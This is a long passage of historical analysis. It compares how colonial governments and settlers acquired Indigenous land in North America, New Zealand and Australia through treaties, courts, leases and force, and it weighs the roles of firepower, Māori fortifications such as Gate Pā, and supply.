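In the Royal Proclamation of 7 October 1763, George III reserved for Indigenous nations the land west of the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. He banned colonists from settling there and ordered those already there to leave. Only the Crown could buy the land, at a public meeting with its owners. But the ban was weak. It applied only "for the present", and the only punishment the King threatened for squatters was his displeasure, according to the full text in Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *The Royal Proclamation of 1763*. In the same document he promised land grants in the colonies to veterans of the war with France, from 50 acres for a private to 5,000 for a field officer, which increased demand for land.

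Colonists already lived west of the line, and speculators held claims there. According to EBSCO's *Pontiac's Resistance*, settlers kept crossing the mountains, and the British agreed to move the boundary because they could not stop them. In 1768 the Board of Trade, which advised the government on the colonies, told Sir William Johnson to negotiate a new line from Fort Stanwix in New York to the point where the Kanawha River joins the Ohio. Johnson and the Six Nations (the Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee) instead extended the line hundreds of miles farther down the Ohio, to the mouth of the Tennessee River. According to the National Park Service's *1768 Boundary Line Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, Johnson's superiors ordered him to renegotiate and he refused.

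The publisher's description of *Speculators in empire* (Campbell, 2012) calls the Fort Stanwix cession the largest in colonial North America. It included most of Kentucky and West Virginia, which together cover about 41 million acres. The same description says that the Iroquois claimed the area but did not occupy it. The Shawnee, Delaware and Cherokee had ancestral homes there. By selling it, the Iroquois steered settlers away from their own country and confirmed their standing with the British. Johnson had his own reasons for wanting the cession. He speculated in land, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix* notes, and the Park Service suggests that he also wanted to keep the western nations from uniting again.

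The Shawnee had not agreed to sell Kentucky, and they fought the settlers who moved there. In 1774 Virginia's governor, Lord Dunmore, marched against the Shawnee and made them accept the Ohio River as the boundary. After the Revolution, the United States demanded huge cessions north of that boundary to punish the nations for siding with Britain, according to Windisch (2018). These demands led to the war of the 1790s.

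Wayne's troops burned villages and cornfields on their way to Fallen Timbers. Macmillan's *Ohio Indians in the Northwest* explains that, with winter approaching, the nations returned to negotiations in a much weaker position. At Greenville in 1795 they ceded about two-thirds of present-day Ohio, roughly 17 million acres. The West Virginia Encyclopedia gives the price as $20,000 in goods at once and $9,500 in goods each year. In exchange, the United States gave up its claims to the other Native land between the Ohio, the Mississippi and the Great Lakes, with listed exceptions. The treaty also allowed the nations to drive off or punish settlers who intruded.

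The nations then lost land even faster, without a war. Between 1803 and 1808, Harrison oversaw eleven treaties that transferred some 30 million acres, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Territorial Land Grab That Pushed Native Americans to the Breaking Point*. That was nearly twice what the nations had ceded at Greenville after a major defeat.

Harrison made his best-known land purchase at Fort Wayne on 30 September 1809. About 1,400 Delaware, Potawatomi, Miami and Eel River people attended, and 23 leaders signed after two weeks of argument. Smithsonian magazine gives the cession as 2.5 million acres, but the State of Indiana's *Treaty with the Delawares etc 1809* and the Citizen Potawatomi Nation's *Treaty of Fort Wayne, the War of 1812* (2021) both give 3 million.

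The price usually given, two cents an acre, depends on the United States paying the promised annuities for ever. Harrison handed over $5,200 in goods, which is less than a fifth of a cent an acre on 3 million acres. He also promised annuities that came to $2,450 a year once the Wea and Kickapoo agreed. At 5 per cent interest, that income is worth $49,000, which brings the total price to about 1.8 cents an acre.

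Tecumseh held that no single nation could sell land, and in 1810 he told Harrison that only a few people had made the sale. Topinabee, a major Potawatomi leader, had not signed the treaty, and the first Potawatomi signature was that of a less prominent man. The Delaware along Indiana's White River had more reason than most to worry about another move. DocsTeach's *Treaty of Fort Wayne* notes that their people had left southern New Jersey and Delaware about a century earlier.

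| Agreement | Land ceded | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Stanwix, 1768 | most of Kentucky and West Virginia (together 41 million acres), plus other land | one payment, to the Six Nations |
| Greenville, 1795 | about 17 million acres | $20,000 in goods, then $9,500 a year |
| Harrison's eleven treaties, 1803–08 | about 30 million acres | varied |
| Fort Wayne, 1809 | 2.5–3 million acres | $5,200 in goods, then up to $2,450 a year |

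### Why governments did not hold settlers back

The British government had some reason to enforce its line, since another war like Pontiac's would have been expensive, but so was guarding hundreds of miles of mountains. To save money, the army abandoned Fort Stanwix in 1765 and Fort Pitt in 1772. Many of the colonists with the most influence over enforcement were also buying western land. George Washington privately told his land agent in 1767 that he saw the Proclamation as a temporary measure to calm the Indians. Although Britain could not hold the line, the ban annoyed colonists who wanted to move west, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* counts it among the causes of the Revolution.

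The United States government sometimes tried to remove squatters. In 1785 its soldiers burned cabins north of the Ohio, but many of the owners came back and rebuilt. The government also had strong reasons to want the land settled. After 1800 it sold public land for at least $2 an acre, about a hundred times what Harrison paid at Fort Wayne. Settlers voted, and a territory with enough of them could become a state. According to the State of Indiana's account, Indiana could not become a state while Native nations held title to the land.

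The British mostly lacked the means to stop their settlers, while the Americans mostly lacked the will. The Greenville treaty gave the nations the right to expel intruders, but this did little to help, because any nation that used it risked killing a settler and restarting the war the treaty had ended.

### New Zealand: confiscation and the Land Court

The Crown first acquired Māori land by purchase. The Treaty of Waitangi made it the only permitted buyer, much as the Proclamation of 1763 had. Between 1844 and 1864 it bought about 34.5 million acres, more than half the country, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe of the South Island. It paid £14,750, about a tenth of a penny an acre, and set aside far smaller reserves than Ngāi Tahu expected. Ngāi Tahu never fought the Crown, so military defeat cannot explain their loss.

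Many North Island tribes refused to sell their land. In December 1863, five months after Governor Grey invaded the Waikato, the colonial parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act. It let the governor take land for settlements in any district where he was satisfied that a tribe, or a considerable part of one, had rebelled since the start of that year. Ministers planned to put military settlers on some of the land, with 50 acres for each private, and to sell the rest to pay for the war, but the sales never covered the cost.

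Because the Act applied to whole districts, Māori who had stayed neutral or helped the Crown lost land along with those who had fought it. Māori could ask a special court for compensation unless the Crown classed them as rebels. The Crown confiscated more than 3 million acres, about 1.2 million of them in the Waikato, and later returned some, often to individuals instead of tribes. Which land it took depended more on how far the army had advanced and how good the soil was than on who had fought the Crown. Ngāti Maniapoto, among the King's firmest supporters, lost very little because the army had stopped short of their country.

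The Native Land Court, which Parliament created in the 1860s, affected many more tribes, including those that had fought for the Crown. The court replaced a community's customary ownership with a legal title that named particular people. Any claimant could bring a block of land before it, and everyone else with a claim then had to attend or risk losing their share. Hearings could keep families in town for weeks, and the families ran up debts for food, lodging, surveys and lawyers. Many could pay these debts only by selling land.

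At first the court usually named no more than ten owners for a block, however many people lived on it. Many Māori regarded the ten as trustees, but the ten could legally sell the land as if it were theirs alone. From 1873 the court had to list every owner, so buyers bought the shares from one owner at a time. Henry Sewell, a government minister, told parliament in 1870 that one aim of the law was "the detribalisation of the Natives". The Kīngitanga had tried to protect land by having tribes agree not to sell, but under the new system a buyer no longer needed the tribe's agreement.

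### Australia: occupation without a treaty

Colonial governments in Australia did not buy the land. In 1835 John Batman, a grazier from Van Diemen's Land, crossed to Port Phillip, the bay where Melbourne now stands. Aboriginal elders there put their marks on a document that he treated as a sale of about 600,000 acres. He gave them blankets, knives, flour and other goods, and promised more every year. The elders may have thought they were giving him permission to visit. Governor Richard Bourke declared the deal void and Batman's party trespassers because, in his view, the land already belonged to the Crown and the elders could not sell it.

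Bourke did not remove the trespassers. The government in Sydney had tried for years to keep colonists inside nineteen surveyed counties, mainly because it could not afford to police the country beyond them. Graziers ignored the limit, and from 1836 the government sold them licences to use land outside it for £10 a year. Bourke's successor, George Gipps, told London in 1840 that he could no more confine the graziers than hold desert nomads inside a circle drawn in the sand.

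Port Phillip had 177 settlers in May 1836, but they brought more than 20,000 sheep. By 1851 the district had about six million sheep. Sheep ate the murnong, a daisy whose root was a staple food, and shepherds kept people away from waterholes. Aboriginal people took sheep in return and sometimes killed shepherds. In April 1838 they attacked a party bringing stock overland near present-day Benalla and killed about eight men. Colonists petitioned Governor Gipps for protection. He answered that he could not make war on Aboriginal people because they were British subjects, but he stationed mounted police along the road. This made it safer for more graziers to come.

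Graziers secured their hold on the land through leases, which the government could grant without the signed consent of the Aboriginal people who lived there. From 1847, graziers could obtain leases of up to fourteen years in the more remote districts. Earl Grey, the colonial secretary in London, insisted that Aboriginal people keep the right to hunt and gather on leased land, but enforcement depended largely on the leaseholders and on officials who sympathised with them.

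### Raid or trade

*Raid or Trade?*, by the American law and economics scholars Anderson and McChesney (1994), tries to explain why governments bought land in some places and took it by force in others. It compares the difficulty of fighting with that of negotiating. Disputes are more likely to turn violent if fighting becomes easier, for instance because one side gets better weapons. The two sides are more likely to bargain if negotiating becomes easier, perhaps because neighbouring tribes all recognise who owns the land. Both examples come from The American Conservative's account of the model.

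Suppose a piece of land is worth $100,000 to either side, settlers have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each side $15,000. Fighting is then worth $65,000 to the settlers on average ($80,000 minus $15,000), so they do better by buying the land for less than $35,000. Fighting is worth $5,000 on average to the Indigenous nation ($20,000 minus $15,000), so it does better by selling for more than $5,000. Both sides therefore prefer a sale at any price between $5,000 and $35,000 to war.

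If the settlers acquire a standing army, their chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, and their own cost falls to $5,000 because taxpayers elsewhere pay most of the expense. They will now pay no more than $10,000 for the land. The nation would lose $10,000 on average by fighting, so it is better off giving up the land for nothing.

In this example the army lowers the price of the land but does not cause a war. More generally, if both sides would lose something by fighting and they agree on the odds, some bargain is better for both of them than war. Explaining wars therefore requires a further reason, such as mistaken guesses about the odds, promises that neither side trusts, or decision-makers who profit from the fighting. Anderson proposed the last of these in a 1995 book. According to *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017), he argued that a standing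 army created full-time officers and officials whose careers and budgets grew through war.

Anderson and McChesney's main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them. Over the next thirty years battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Anderson and McChesney connect the change to the standing army established during the war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militia, which made them more willing to negotiate. The United States also paid for land, spending some $800 million by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute.

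The count does not show that the army caused the change. The frontier was also moving onto the Great Plains in those years, where the nations were different and fought differently. Treaties stopped partly because Congress banned new ones in 1871, after the House of Representatives objected to paying for agreements that only the Senate had approved. Officials kept making similar agreements under another name.

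The date of the standing army is also doubtful. Windisch finds that St Clair's defeat in 1791 had already persuaded American politicians that they needed one, half a century before the Mexican War. The division between soldiers and settlers was not clean either. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that settler paramilitaries received federal money for raids on Native villages, and that state troops served under federal command. Settlers in the militia period therefore did not always pay for their own wars.

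More seriously, the model counts a treaty as trade even when a threat of force set the price. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded from the terms of American treaties that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. Everyone at the Fort Wayne treaty council knew that Wayne's army had destroyed the cornfields fifteen years earlier. That threat would have been present even if Harrison used no fraud or coercion at the council, as the lawyer Elmore Barce insisted in his 1915 defense of the treaty.

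The model also treats each side as a single bargainer, but a buyer who can choose among sellers does not have to satisfy the people who would fight for the land. Johnson bought Kentucky from nations that did not live there. In New Zealand, the Land Court made ownership clearer and sales easier, which should favour peaceful exchange under the model. Sales replaced war, but Māori lost land quickly because a few named owners could sell what a whole community used.

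Still, the model explains some of the differences between the colonies. The Crown bought land while Māori were too strong to conquer cheaply, then turned to force in 1863, when it had thousands of British regular soldiers in the country, largely at British expense. In Australia, graziers faced small, separate groups that they could attack easily, while negotiating with all of them would have taken much more effort. But expense and effort were not the only considerations there. Batman was willing to pay for land, but the governor cancelled the deal because he would not recognise the sellers as owners.

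### A structure or a process

Patrick Wolfe's broader explanation was that settlers who want land need the local people gone, whereas colonisers who want labour need them to stay. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) described invasion as "a structure not an event", driven by a "logic of elimination". Elimination could mean mass killing, but also removal, confinement, assimilation or anything else that ended Indigenous peoples' existence as separate peoples with a claim to the land.

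Wolfe meant by this that invasion continues after the fighting ends, so the Native Land Court was as much a part of it as Grey's army. He developed the idea partly in response to the Mabo decision of 1992 and the law that followed, which let Aboriginal Australians claim land if they could prove a continuous connection to it. He thought these changes tied their claims more tightly to a system that settlers still controlled.

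Wolfe's thesis accounts well for losses between wars, but historians have several objections, which Schayegh (2024) brings together in *Settler colonial studies*. One is that scholars who follow Wolfe generally count a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became a majority and gained independence. This excludes French Algeria, Portuguese Angola and South Africa, although settlers there had many of the same aims. Schayegh found that 84 per cent of the articles in the field's main journal from 2011 to 2021 dealt with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Israel and Palestine. Defining settler colonies as places where settlers won takes their victory for granted and prevents historians from learning from the cases where settlers lost.

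Other critics say that Wolfe and his followers mistake what settlers wanted for what they achieved, and so give too little weight to Indigenous resistance. Wolfe accepted that Indigenous people acted for themselves but rarely examined how. Kauanui, in *A Structure, Not an Event*, warns that scholars who cite him without studying Indigenous peoples can repeat their removal by leaving them out of the scholarship. Historians also question his sharp division between settlers and natives. Australian graziers, townspeople and labourers disagreed about how to treat Aboriginal people, some Aboriginal men served in the Native Police, and indentured workers from Asia fitted neither group easily.

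Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker, historians of North America, think that calling settler colonialism a "structure" makes its history sound fixed. They prefer "process," which leaves room for turning points. The history of the Ohio country supports their view. If Johnson had obeyed his instructions in 1768, the line would have met the Ohio at the Kanawha, and most of Kentucky would have stayed closed to legal settlement. Squatters would probably have gone there anyway, as they had crossed the line of 1763. But they would have had no valid titles, and a British promise would have supported the Shawnee claim when the Shawnee fought to keep them out.

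## Firepower

Treaties, courts and leases transferred much of the land on paper, and soldiers and police stood ready to enforce them. Better European weapons explain the success of these forces least well in North America, where Native nations had been using guns for more than a century before Pontiac's War.

### Nations that stayed well armed

The historian David Silverman (2016) argues in *Thundersticks* that guns strengthened Native nations for some two hundred years and that a lack of guns does not explain their defeat. Silverman writes in a summary of the book, which Holden (2016) posted as *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America*, that most nations "remained well armed right up to the moment of their subjugation". In some cases they had better guns and were better shots than the colonial forces they met.

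A nation that bought from a single colony risked losing its supply in a quarrel, so most nations cultivated several sellers: English, French, Dutch and Spanish traders, rival English colonies, and other Native peoples who worked as middlemen. Traders wanted furs and deerskins, while colonial governments wanted allies and often gave away guns, powder and repairs to get them. In 1716, according to extracts from the book reproduced in Friedemann's *A book review of "Thundersticks"*, the governor-general of New France recommended giving away 600 guns, 40,000 pounds of powder and 60,000 pounds of lead every year. At about 100 grains of powder a shot, and 7,000 grains to the pound, that was enough powder for 2.8 million shots a year.

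Silverman argues that the faults of these early muskets mattered little in an ambush. Seventeenth-century muskets were unreliable beyond about 50 yards, but warriors usually fired one or two volleys from much closer and then attacked with tomahawks and clubs. A musket ball carried about six times the energy of an arrow and could pass through grass and thickets that would have deflected an arrow. Silverman is replying to other historians, who have described the muskets as slow, fragile and inaccurate and have suggested that Native people valued them mainly for their noise and smoke.

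Guns decided some wars, mostly between Native nations. In the 1630s and 1640s the Iroquois bought muskets from the Dutch, at first for as many as twenty beaver pelts each. Their Huron enemies had far fewer, and the Iroquois destroyed the Huron confederacy in 1648–49. But other neighbours of the Iroquois soon found their own suppliers. In 1663, within about thirty years of the first Dutch sales, Iroquois attacks on the Susquehannock and on a Sokoki fort in New England both failed.

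Native nations had firearms comparable to those of the armies that later defeated them. When the Lakota leader Crazy Horse surrendered to the United States in 1877, his people handed over 120 rifles and muskets and 75 pistols, and probably kept some back. Many of the rifles were the same model that the army issued to its troops. Silverman attributes the collapse of Native resistance mostly to hunger and exhaustion after armies burned food stores and attacked families. He also cites the number of settlers and the Native allies who fought on their side.

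The weak point in Native firepower was that no Native nation could manufacture guns or gunpowder, as the historian Brian DeLay observed in a review of Silverman's book. Native people could meet some of their other needs without Europeans. The review *"Allese Rondade", that is to say, 'Shoot!'*, in Origins, mentions the smithing tools that archaeologists have recorded at Native camps, and men learned to cast their own bullets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers*, the Seminoles of Florida raided sugar plantations for lead-lined vats and melted them down for ammunition. But every shot used up powder, which they could replace only through trade, gifts or capture.

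Silverman accepts that this dependence could be fatal for a nation with only one supplier. In King Philip's War of 1675–76, the Native peoples of southern New England fought the colonists who sold them most of their powder. English traders obeyed the ban on sales better than usual, and the warring nations had only tenuous links to other sellers. Silverman calls going to war in that position "dangerous, even suicidal". After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, the nations around the Great Lakes were much closer to relying on a single supplier than they had been for generations.

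### Powder in Pontiac's War

According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Pontiac*, Amherst at first took Johnson's advice to keep letting officers give the nations supplies and munitions, but only until regular trade began. After that, he expected the nations to buy what they needed. In September 1761, just before opening a conference at Detroit, Johnson received a letter from Amherst that forbade buying good conduct with presents. Johnson thought the order so unwise that he kept it from the assembled leaders and offered them presents anyway.

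In another letter to Johnson, held by the New York Public Library and apparently also from Amherst in 1761, the writer urged caution in giving out ammunition. He also wanted the western nations to know that he would "extirpate them root and branch" if they started hostilities. By the end of the hunting season in spring 1762, powder and lead were seriously scarce. Johnson asked for a return to French practice, and Amherst refused. According to Lumen Learning's history of the period, most Native Americans saw the limits on guns and ammunition as an attempt to disarm them before a war, although Amherst may have been thinking as much about money.

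The restrictions therefore helped to start the war, but it is less certain that they also ended it. Macmillan's textbook *The American Promise* describes the Native nations as short of ammunition when the uprising faded in early 1764, and the British as "tired and broke". According to another Macmillan textbook, Pontiac's followers ran out of guns and ammunition without French support and had to retreat. But Silverman's summary lists Pontiac's War among four wars in which governments struggled to keep munitions from their enemies. Some traders ignored such bans even when they risked execution, and some army officers sold munitions to the enemy for profit.

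Those who emphasise shortage can point to the scarcity of 1762 and the loss of French support. During the siege of Detroit, Pontiac sent for help to Fort de Chartres on the Mississippi, which still had a French commandant. In late July he learned that no reinforcements would come. Meanwhile, a British schooner and a sloop kept supplying the garrison with food and ammunition, and he could not stop them.

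The length of the fighting gives some support to Silverman's side. Powder was scarce a year before the war, yet the warriors captured eight forts, which presumably gave them some powder, and besieged Detroit from May to the end of October. On the night of 1 August they broke up a sortie of 247 soldiers at what became known as Bloody Run. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography does not attribute the end of the siege to a lack of powder. The Potawatomi and some of the Hurons left the alliance in July, after quarrels that included the killing of prisoners. Most of the remaining Ojibwe and Ottawa left in October for their winter hunting grounds, and a French messenger then confirmed that France had made peace.

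The October departures fit either view. Men who expected no new supply had good reason to save their remaining powder for the winter hunt, but they would have gone hunting even if powder had been plentiful. The two accounts can also be partly reconciled, because a ban that smugglers evade can still make powder scarce and expensive. Silverman himself writes that embargoes could leave Native nations short of arms without cutting them off entirely. Most likely, the shortage made it harder to keep fighting into 1764 but never disarmed the nations.

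The British had a clearer advantage in artillery and walls. Without cannon, Pontiac could have taken Detroit only by a massed charge, with heavy losses. His allies lived in small communities and did not regard any warrior as expendable.

### How the gunfighter pā worked

Māori too had to import their powder, but in the 1850s Governor Thomas Gore Browne made this easy by relaxing the controls on sales. *England and the Maori Wars* quotes William Swainson, who wrote in 1863 that in nine months the authorities had allowed Māori to buy nearly 8,000 pounds of powder, more than 300 double-barrelled guns and nearly 500 single-barrelled ones. At roughly 70 shots to the pound, that was enough powder for some 560,000 shots. Lead was harder to get. Smugglers brought some from Auckland, and when it ran short Māori fired bullets made of puriri and other hard woods.

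British soldiers had rifles, which were accurate at much longer range than double-barrelled guns. But Captain Pasley of the Royal Engineers, who wrote about the Taranaki fighting in 1862, considered double-barrelled guns much more effective at close quarters. A man with two barrels could fire twice before he had to reload. Māori engineers designed their forts so that the fighting would happen at close range.

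The gunfighter pā, as historians call this kind of fort, had three main parts. Its outer fence, often light, hid the works behind it and slowed attackers. Trenches behind the fence, many roofed with timber and earth, let men fire at ground level while exposing very little of themselves. The defenders also dug bombproof shelters, called rua, where they waited during bombardments.

An attack on such a fort usually began with artillery. The shells wrecked the fence, but most of the garrison was underground. When the guns stopped and the infantry advanced, the defenders returned to their trenches. Pasley noted that artillery could seldom make a serious breach in a stockade, even at short range. Attackers then had to climb the fence or cut through it a few feet from the guns of defenders they could hardly see.

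### Gate Pā, 29 April 1864

The best-known test of the design came near Tauranga, on the east coast of the North Island. In January 1864 Grey sent troops there, partly to stop men and arms from reaching the Waikato. Rāwiri Puhirake, a chief of Ngāi Te Rangi, responded by fortifying Pukehinahina, a low hill beside a gate on the edge of the mission land, less than five kilometres from the British camp.

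Pene Taka Tuaia designed the fort, which the British called Gate Pā. According to NZHistory, people said he had learned military engineering in the Northern War of 1845–46. The main redoubt was about 80 metres long and 18 wide, with three lines of covered trenches. A ditch and bank joined it to a smaller redoubt. Tuaia's men dug many small shelters rather than a few big ones, so that a direct hit would kill only a few people. The usual figure for the garrison is about 250, but Prickett, in *Maori Casualties at Pukehinahina (Gate Pa), 29 April 1864*, prefers "under 200", the number a wounded prisoner gave the next morning.

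Lieutenant-General Duncan Cameron brought 1,700 men and, according to Scoop's *150 years since the Battle of Gate Pā*, 17 artillery pieces. The largest were Armstrong guns that fired shells of up to 110 pounds. He placed the 68th Regiment behind the hill to prevent escape. His gunners then fired for about eight hours, in the heaviest bombardment of the New Zealand Wars.

Much of the bombardment at Gate Pā missed. The biggest guns were too close to fire accurately, and some shells flew over the hill towards the 68th Regiment. The defenders had also put their flag about 50 metres behind the fort, which briefly deceived the gunners, according to NZHistory's *Bombardment of Pukehinahina (Gate Pā) begins*. The defenders fired little in return, and by mid-afternoon the fort seemed lifeless.

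At 4 p.m. an assault party of 300 soldiers and sailors advanced four abreast, with another 300 men in reserve. They got through the breach easily and entered a maze of trenches, where men they could not see shot at them, in some cases from below. Most of their officers fell. Some defenders tried to leave by the back, met the 68th Regiment and turned round. The attackers mistook them for reinforcements and fled. The assault had lasted about ten minutes. The British lost 35 killed and 75 wounded, equal to nearly a fifth of the assault party and reserve combined.

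The shelters protected most of the Māori garrison. British soldiers laid out 19 bodies the next morning, and the local civil commissioner reported that shot or shell had killed no more than four or five of them. NZHistory estimates that the whole bombardment killed at most 15, which would be less than a tenth of the garrison after eight hours of shelling. Several of the men killed by the guns were in the open. Two survivors remembered that an early shot struck one or two men who were leading prayers. One survivor also described how a tohunga, a ritual expert, was killed some hours later while reciting incantations in an exposed position. Prickett thinks that about 30 Māori were killed or missing in all.

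The fort's design only partly explains the result. If the 68th had let the retreating defenders through, the attackers might not have panicked. Cameron still gained the hill, because the garrison slipped away in the night with its wounded.

### Belich's claim and his critics

Belich's 1986 history of the wars centred on such battles. An earlier historian had written in 1981 that Māori "had no ultimate answer" to the rifle, the Armstrong gun and the sap, a covered trench that besiegers dig towards a fort. Belich replied that the pā was that answer. He thought Victorian writers, and the historians who relied on them, had failed to recognise how good Māori engineering was because they did not expect it to be good.

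In *British Logistics in the New Zealand Wars, 1845-66*, Taylor (2004) accepts that a modern pā could defeat a British attack in the right circumstances. But he argues that Māori could not have sustained a war based on pā for long, and notes that some Māori later said so. The British could lose a battle, replace the men and try again. According to Taylor, other historians have accused Belich of presenting only the facts that supported his case.

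Taylor's objection is mostly about supply, so it doesn't refute Belich's narrower claim about artillery. The battle at Te Ranga, seven weeks after Gate Pā and a few kilometres away, tested that claim more directly. Simons explains in *Overview* that the British had mistakenly given Māori plenty of time to build the fort at Gate Pā. Afterwards they sent out patrols, and on 21 June a patrol found Māori starting another fort. Colonel Henry Greer attacked the same day.

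| | Gate Pā, 29 April 1864 | Te Ranga, 21 June 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the fort | finished | begun that morning |
| Māori defenders | 200–250 | about 500 |
| British force | 1,700 | about 600 |
| Māori killed | about 25–30 | about 110 |

Greer attacked Te Ranga with about a third as many men as Cameron had at Gate Pā seven weeks earlier, and he faced at least twice as many defenders. He still won easily, with a bayonet charge into shallow trenches. Neither side's weapons had changed between the battles, so most of the difference in outcome must be due to the state of the fort. The numbers for Te Ranga come from Simons and from Liddle, in *Gateway to Tauranga's History*.

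Belich's argument therefore holds for a finished pā whose attackers were willing to storm it. But a pā took time to build, and attackers could strike before it was finished. They could also dig a sap towards it or march around it. The garrison could not hold ground indefinitely either. At Gate Pā, the defenders inflicted heavy losses and then withdrew. This made sense because Māori could not replace their dead, but it did not keep the British out of Tauranga.

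### Spear and musket in Australia

Aboriginal Australians seldom fought with guns, and Silverman's account of North America suggests why. Native nations there obtained guns because colonists badly wanted their furs and their help against rival empires. Graziers in Australia wanted grass and water, and no rival empire on the continent competed with them for Aboriginal help. Without a similar trade, few Aboriginal groups could acquire many guns or count on getting powder.

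For the first sixty years or so, fighting with spears against guns was less of a handicap than it sounds. Settlers usually carried smoothbore muskets or shotguns, and a skilled man with a spear could match these weapons in several respects.

| | Spear | Smoothbore musket | Breech-loading rifle (from the late 1860s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful range against one person | some tens of metres, more with a spear-thrower | about 50–100 metres | several hundred metres |
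| Rate | several throws a minute, until the spears ran out | two or three shots a minute for a trained soldier | about ten shots a minute |
| In rain | unaffected | often failed to fire | metal cartridges kept the powder dry |
| Supply | local wood and stone | imported powder and lead | imported cartridges |

A musket ball did more damage than a spear and was almost impossible to dodge. But a settler who fired and missed needed twenty seconds or more to reload, and in that time an attacker within range could throw several spears. The noise and smoke of the shot also revealed his position, while a man could throw a spear silently from cover.

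A man could carry only a few spears, each throw needed a clear path to the target, and people who saw a spear coming could sometimes dodge it. Men with spears usually lost on open ground against a line of soldiers who took turns firing. They did best in small surprise attacks.

### The Black War

Aboriginal people in eastern Van Diemen's Land fought in this way on a large scale. Clements's *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (2013) catalogues every recorded violent incident of the Black War, which he dates from 1824 to 1831. Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830. Aboriginal people killed 223 colonists, wounded 226, burned dozens of properties and speared thousands of sheep and cattle, according to his extract in The Conversation, *Tasmania's Black War*. The colonists' annual per-capita death rate was two and a half times that of Australians in the Second World War.

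Aboriginal Tasmanian attackers had few, if any, guns and did not use the spear-thrower, which gave mainland spears extra range. They relied on concealment and timing. The Tasmanian Museum and Art Gallery's *Tasmanian Aboriginal spear* explains that men would walk up to a hut apparently unarmed, dragging their spears through the grass between their toes. The museum's example is a short stabbing spear that came from the body of a ploughman.

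Clements found that Aboriginal people almost always attacked huts by day, while colonists attacked camps by night. Each side chose the hours that suited its weapons. By day a war party could watch an isolated hut and choose when to attack. At night a campfire showed colonists where a band was sleeping, and at a few paces a musket's poor accuracy hardly mattered.

Clements told The Examiner (*Black War horrors finally told*) that he began his research believing Aboriginal Tasmanians had been relatively helpless, but changed his mind. Colonial forces could not bring them to battle. In 1830 the government sent about 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the country in a long cordon known as the Black Line, which Manera calls a spectacular failure.

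Aboriginal losses were nevertheless ruinous. Clements estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the war zone and that colonists killed more than 600 of them, according to The Conversation's *Noted works*. Attacks peaked when few people were left to make them. By the end of 1831 most of the survivors in the east had given up fighting, and the government moved them to an island in Bass Strait.

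On these figures, colonists killed about 600 Aboriginal people and lost 223 of their own, a ratio of about 2.7 to one. If the two populations had been the same size, that ratio would not have suggested a crushing advantage in weapons. But the 600 deaths were more than half of the Aboriginal population, while arriving convicts and free migrants more than replaced the colonists who died.

### Horses and breech-loaders

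Two later changes made spears much less effective on the mainland. One was the use of horses. Soldiers on foot could rarely catch Aboriginal fighters, who knew the country and travelled light, but mounted men could follow tracks for days and overtake people on open plains before they reached cover. Manera mentions mounted police in the Hunter Valley in the mid-1820s and later in what is now Victoria. Horses helped less in mountains, swamps and thick scrub, where Aboriginal groups often took refuge.

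The breech-loading rifle followed in the late 1860s. A soldier loaded it from the rear with a ready-made cartridge, so he could reload quickly, even while lying down or behind a tree. He could also hit people from well beyond spear range. Forces such as the Native Police in Queensland could now send out a handful of mounted men with little fear of losing any.

Estimated death tolls are consistent with a widening gap in firepower. The older national estimates imply six to ten Aboriginal deaths for every settler death, compared with fewer than three in the Black War. But the national figures are far less certain than Clements's count of colonists killed. They also include many massacres from the musket period, such as those of the 1830s and 1840s, so better weapons cannot explain the whole difference. Settlers on the mainland more often attacked in organised parties, and often surprised whole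 camps.

### Where weapons decided the outcome

Settlers gained much of the land south of the Great Lakes before they had a large advantage in small arms. By 1809, the nations there had lost most of Ohio and much of Indiana to people whose muskets and rifles were similar to their own. Repeating rifles came half a century later. Tecumseh's followers, whom the British helped to arm, also faced no great gap in small arms. In Pontiac's War, superior firepower did save Detroit, because warriors without cannon could not break in. The British kept a base on the upper lakes, but this firepower gave them no means of conquering the surrounding countryside.

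Artillery mattered more in New Zealand, though less than Cameron expected. It failed against finished earthworks at Gate Pā. At Te Ranga, speed gave the British the decisive advantage, and Māori suffered their heaviest losses there in hand-to-hand fighting. Simons believes this defeat broke Māori resistance in the Tauranga district. Yet Ngāti Maniapoto and the King stayed behind their boundary for most of the next two decades, even though the colony then had better rifles than Cameron's army had carried.

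In Australia, the importance of firepower depended on the period. Graziers had taken over Port Phillip by 1851, fifteen years before the British army adopted a breech-loader. Horses helped them, but they had no rifle that could both outrange a spear and fire ten times a minute. In Queensland and the north, where settlers were fewer and the fighting lasted into the twentieth century, mounted men with breech-loaders had an overwhelming advantage. Firepower was probably decisive in many districts there, because it let a few men hold country they could not have held with muskets.

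## Food, transport and the ability to keep fighting

A force could hold a district only while it had food there. Most Indigenous fighters were also providers. Around the Great Lakes, women grew the corn, but men hunted for meat and for skins to trade for cloth, tools and gunpowder. Māori men cleared ground, planted and fished. When these men went to war, others had to do their work or it went undone. Settler governments could pay full-time soldiers and feed them on flour, beef and oats from places the war never reached.

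This did not help settlers much in a short campaign. In an 1851 letter to London, which Taylor quotes, Governor Grey wrote that Māori war parties moved without baggage and lived on fern root and potatoes that the women carried. He thought they could live in country where his own troops could not. A British soldier carried about 70 pounds and depended on a road or a boat for the rest of his supplies. The lighter force usually had the advantage for a few weeks, but after a few months its men were needed at home.

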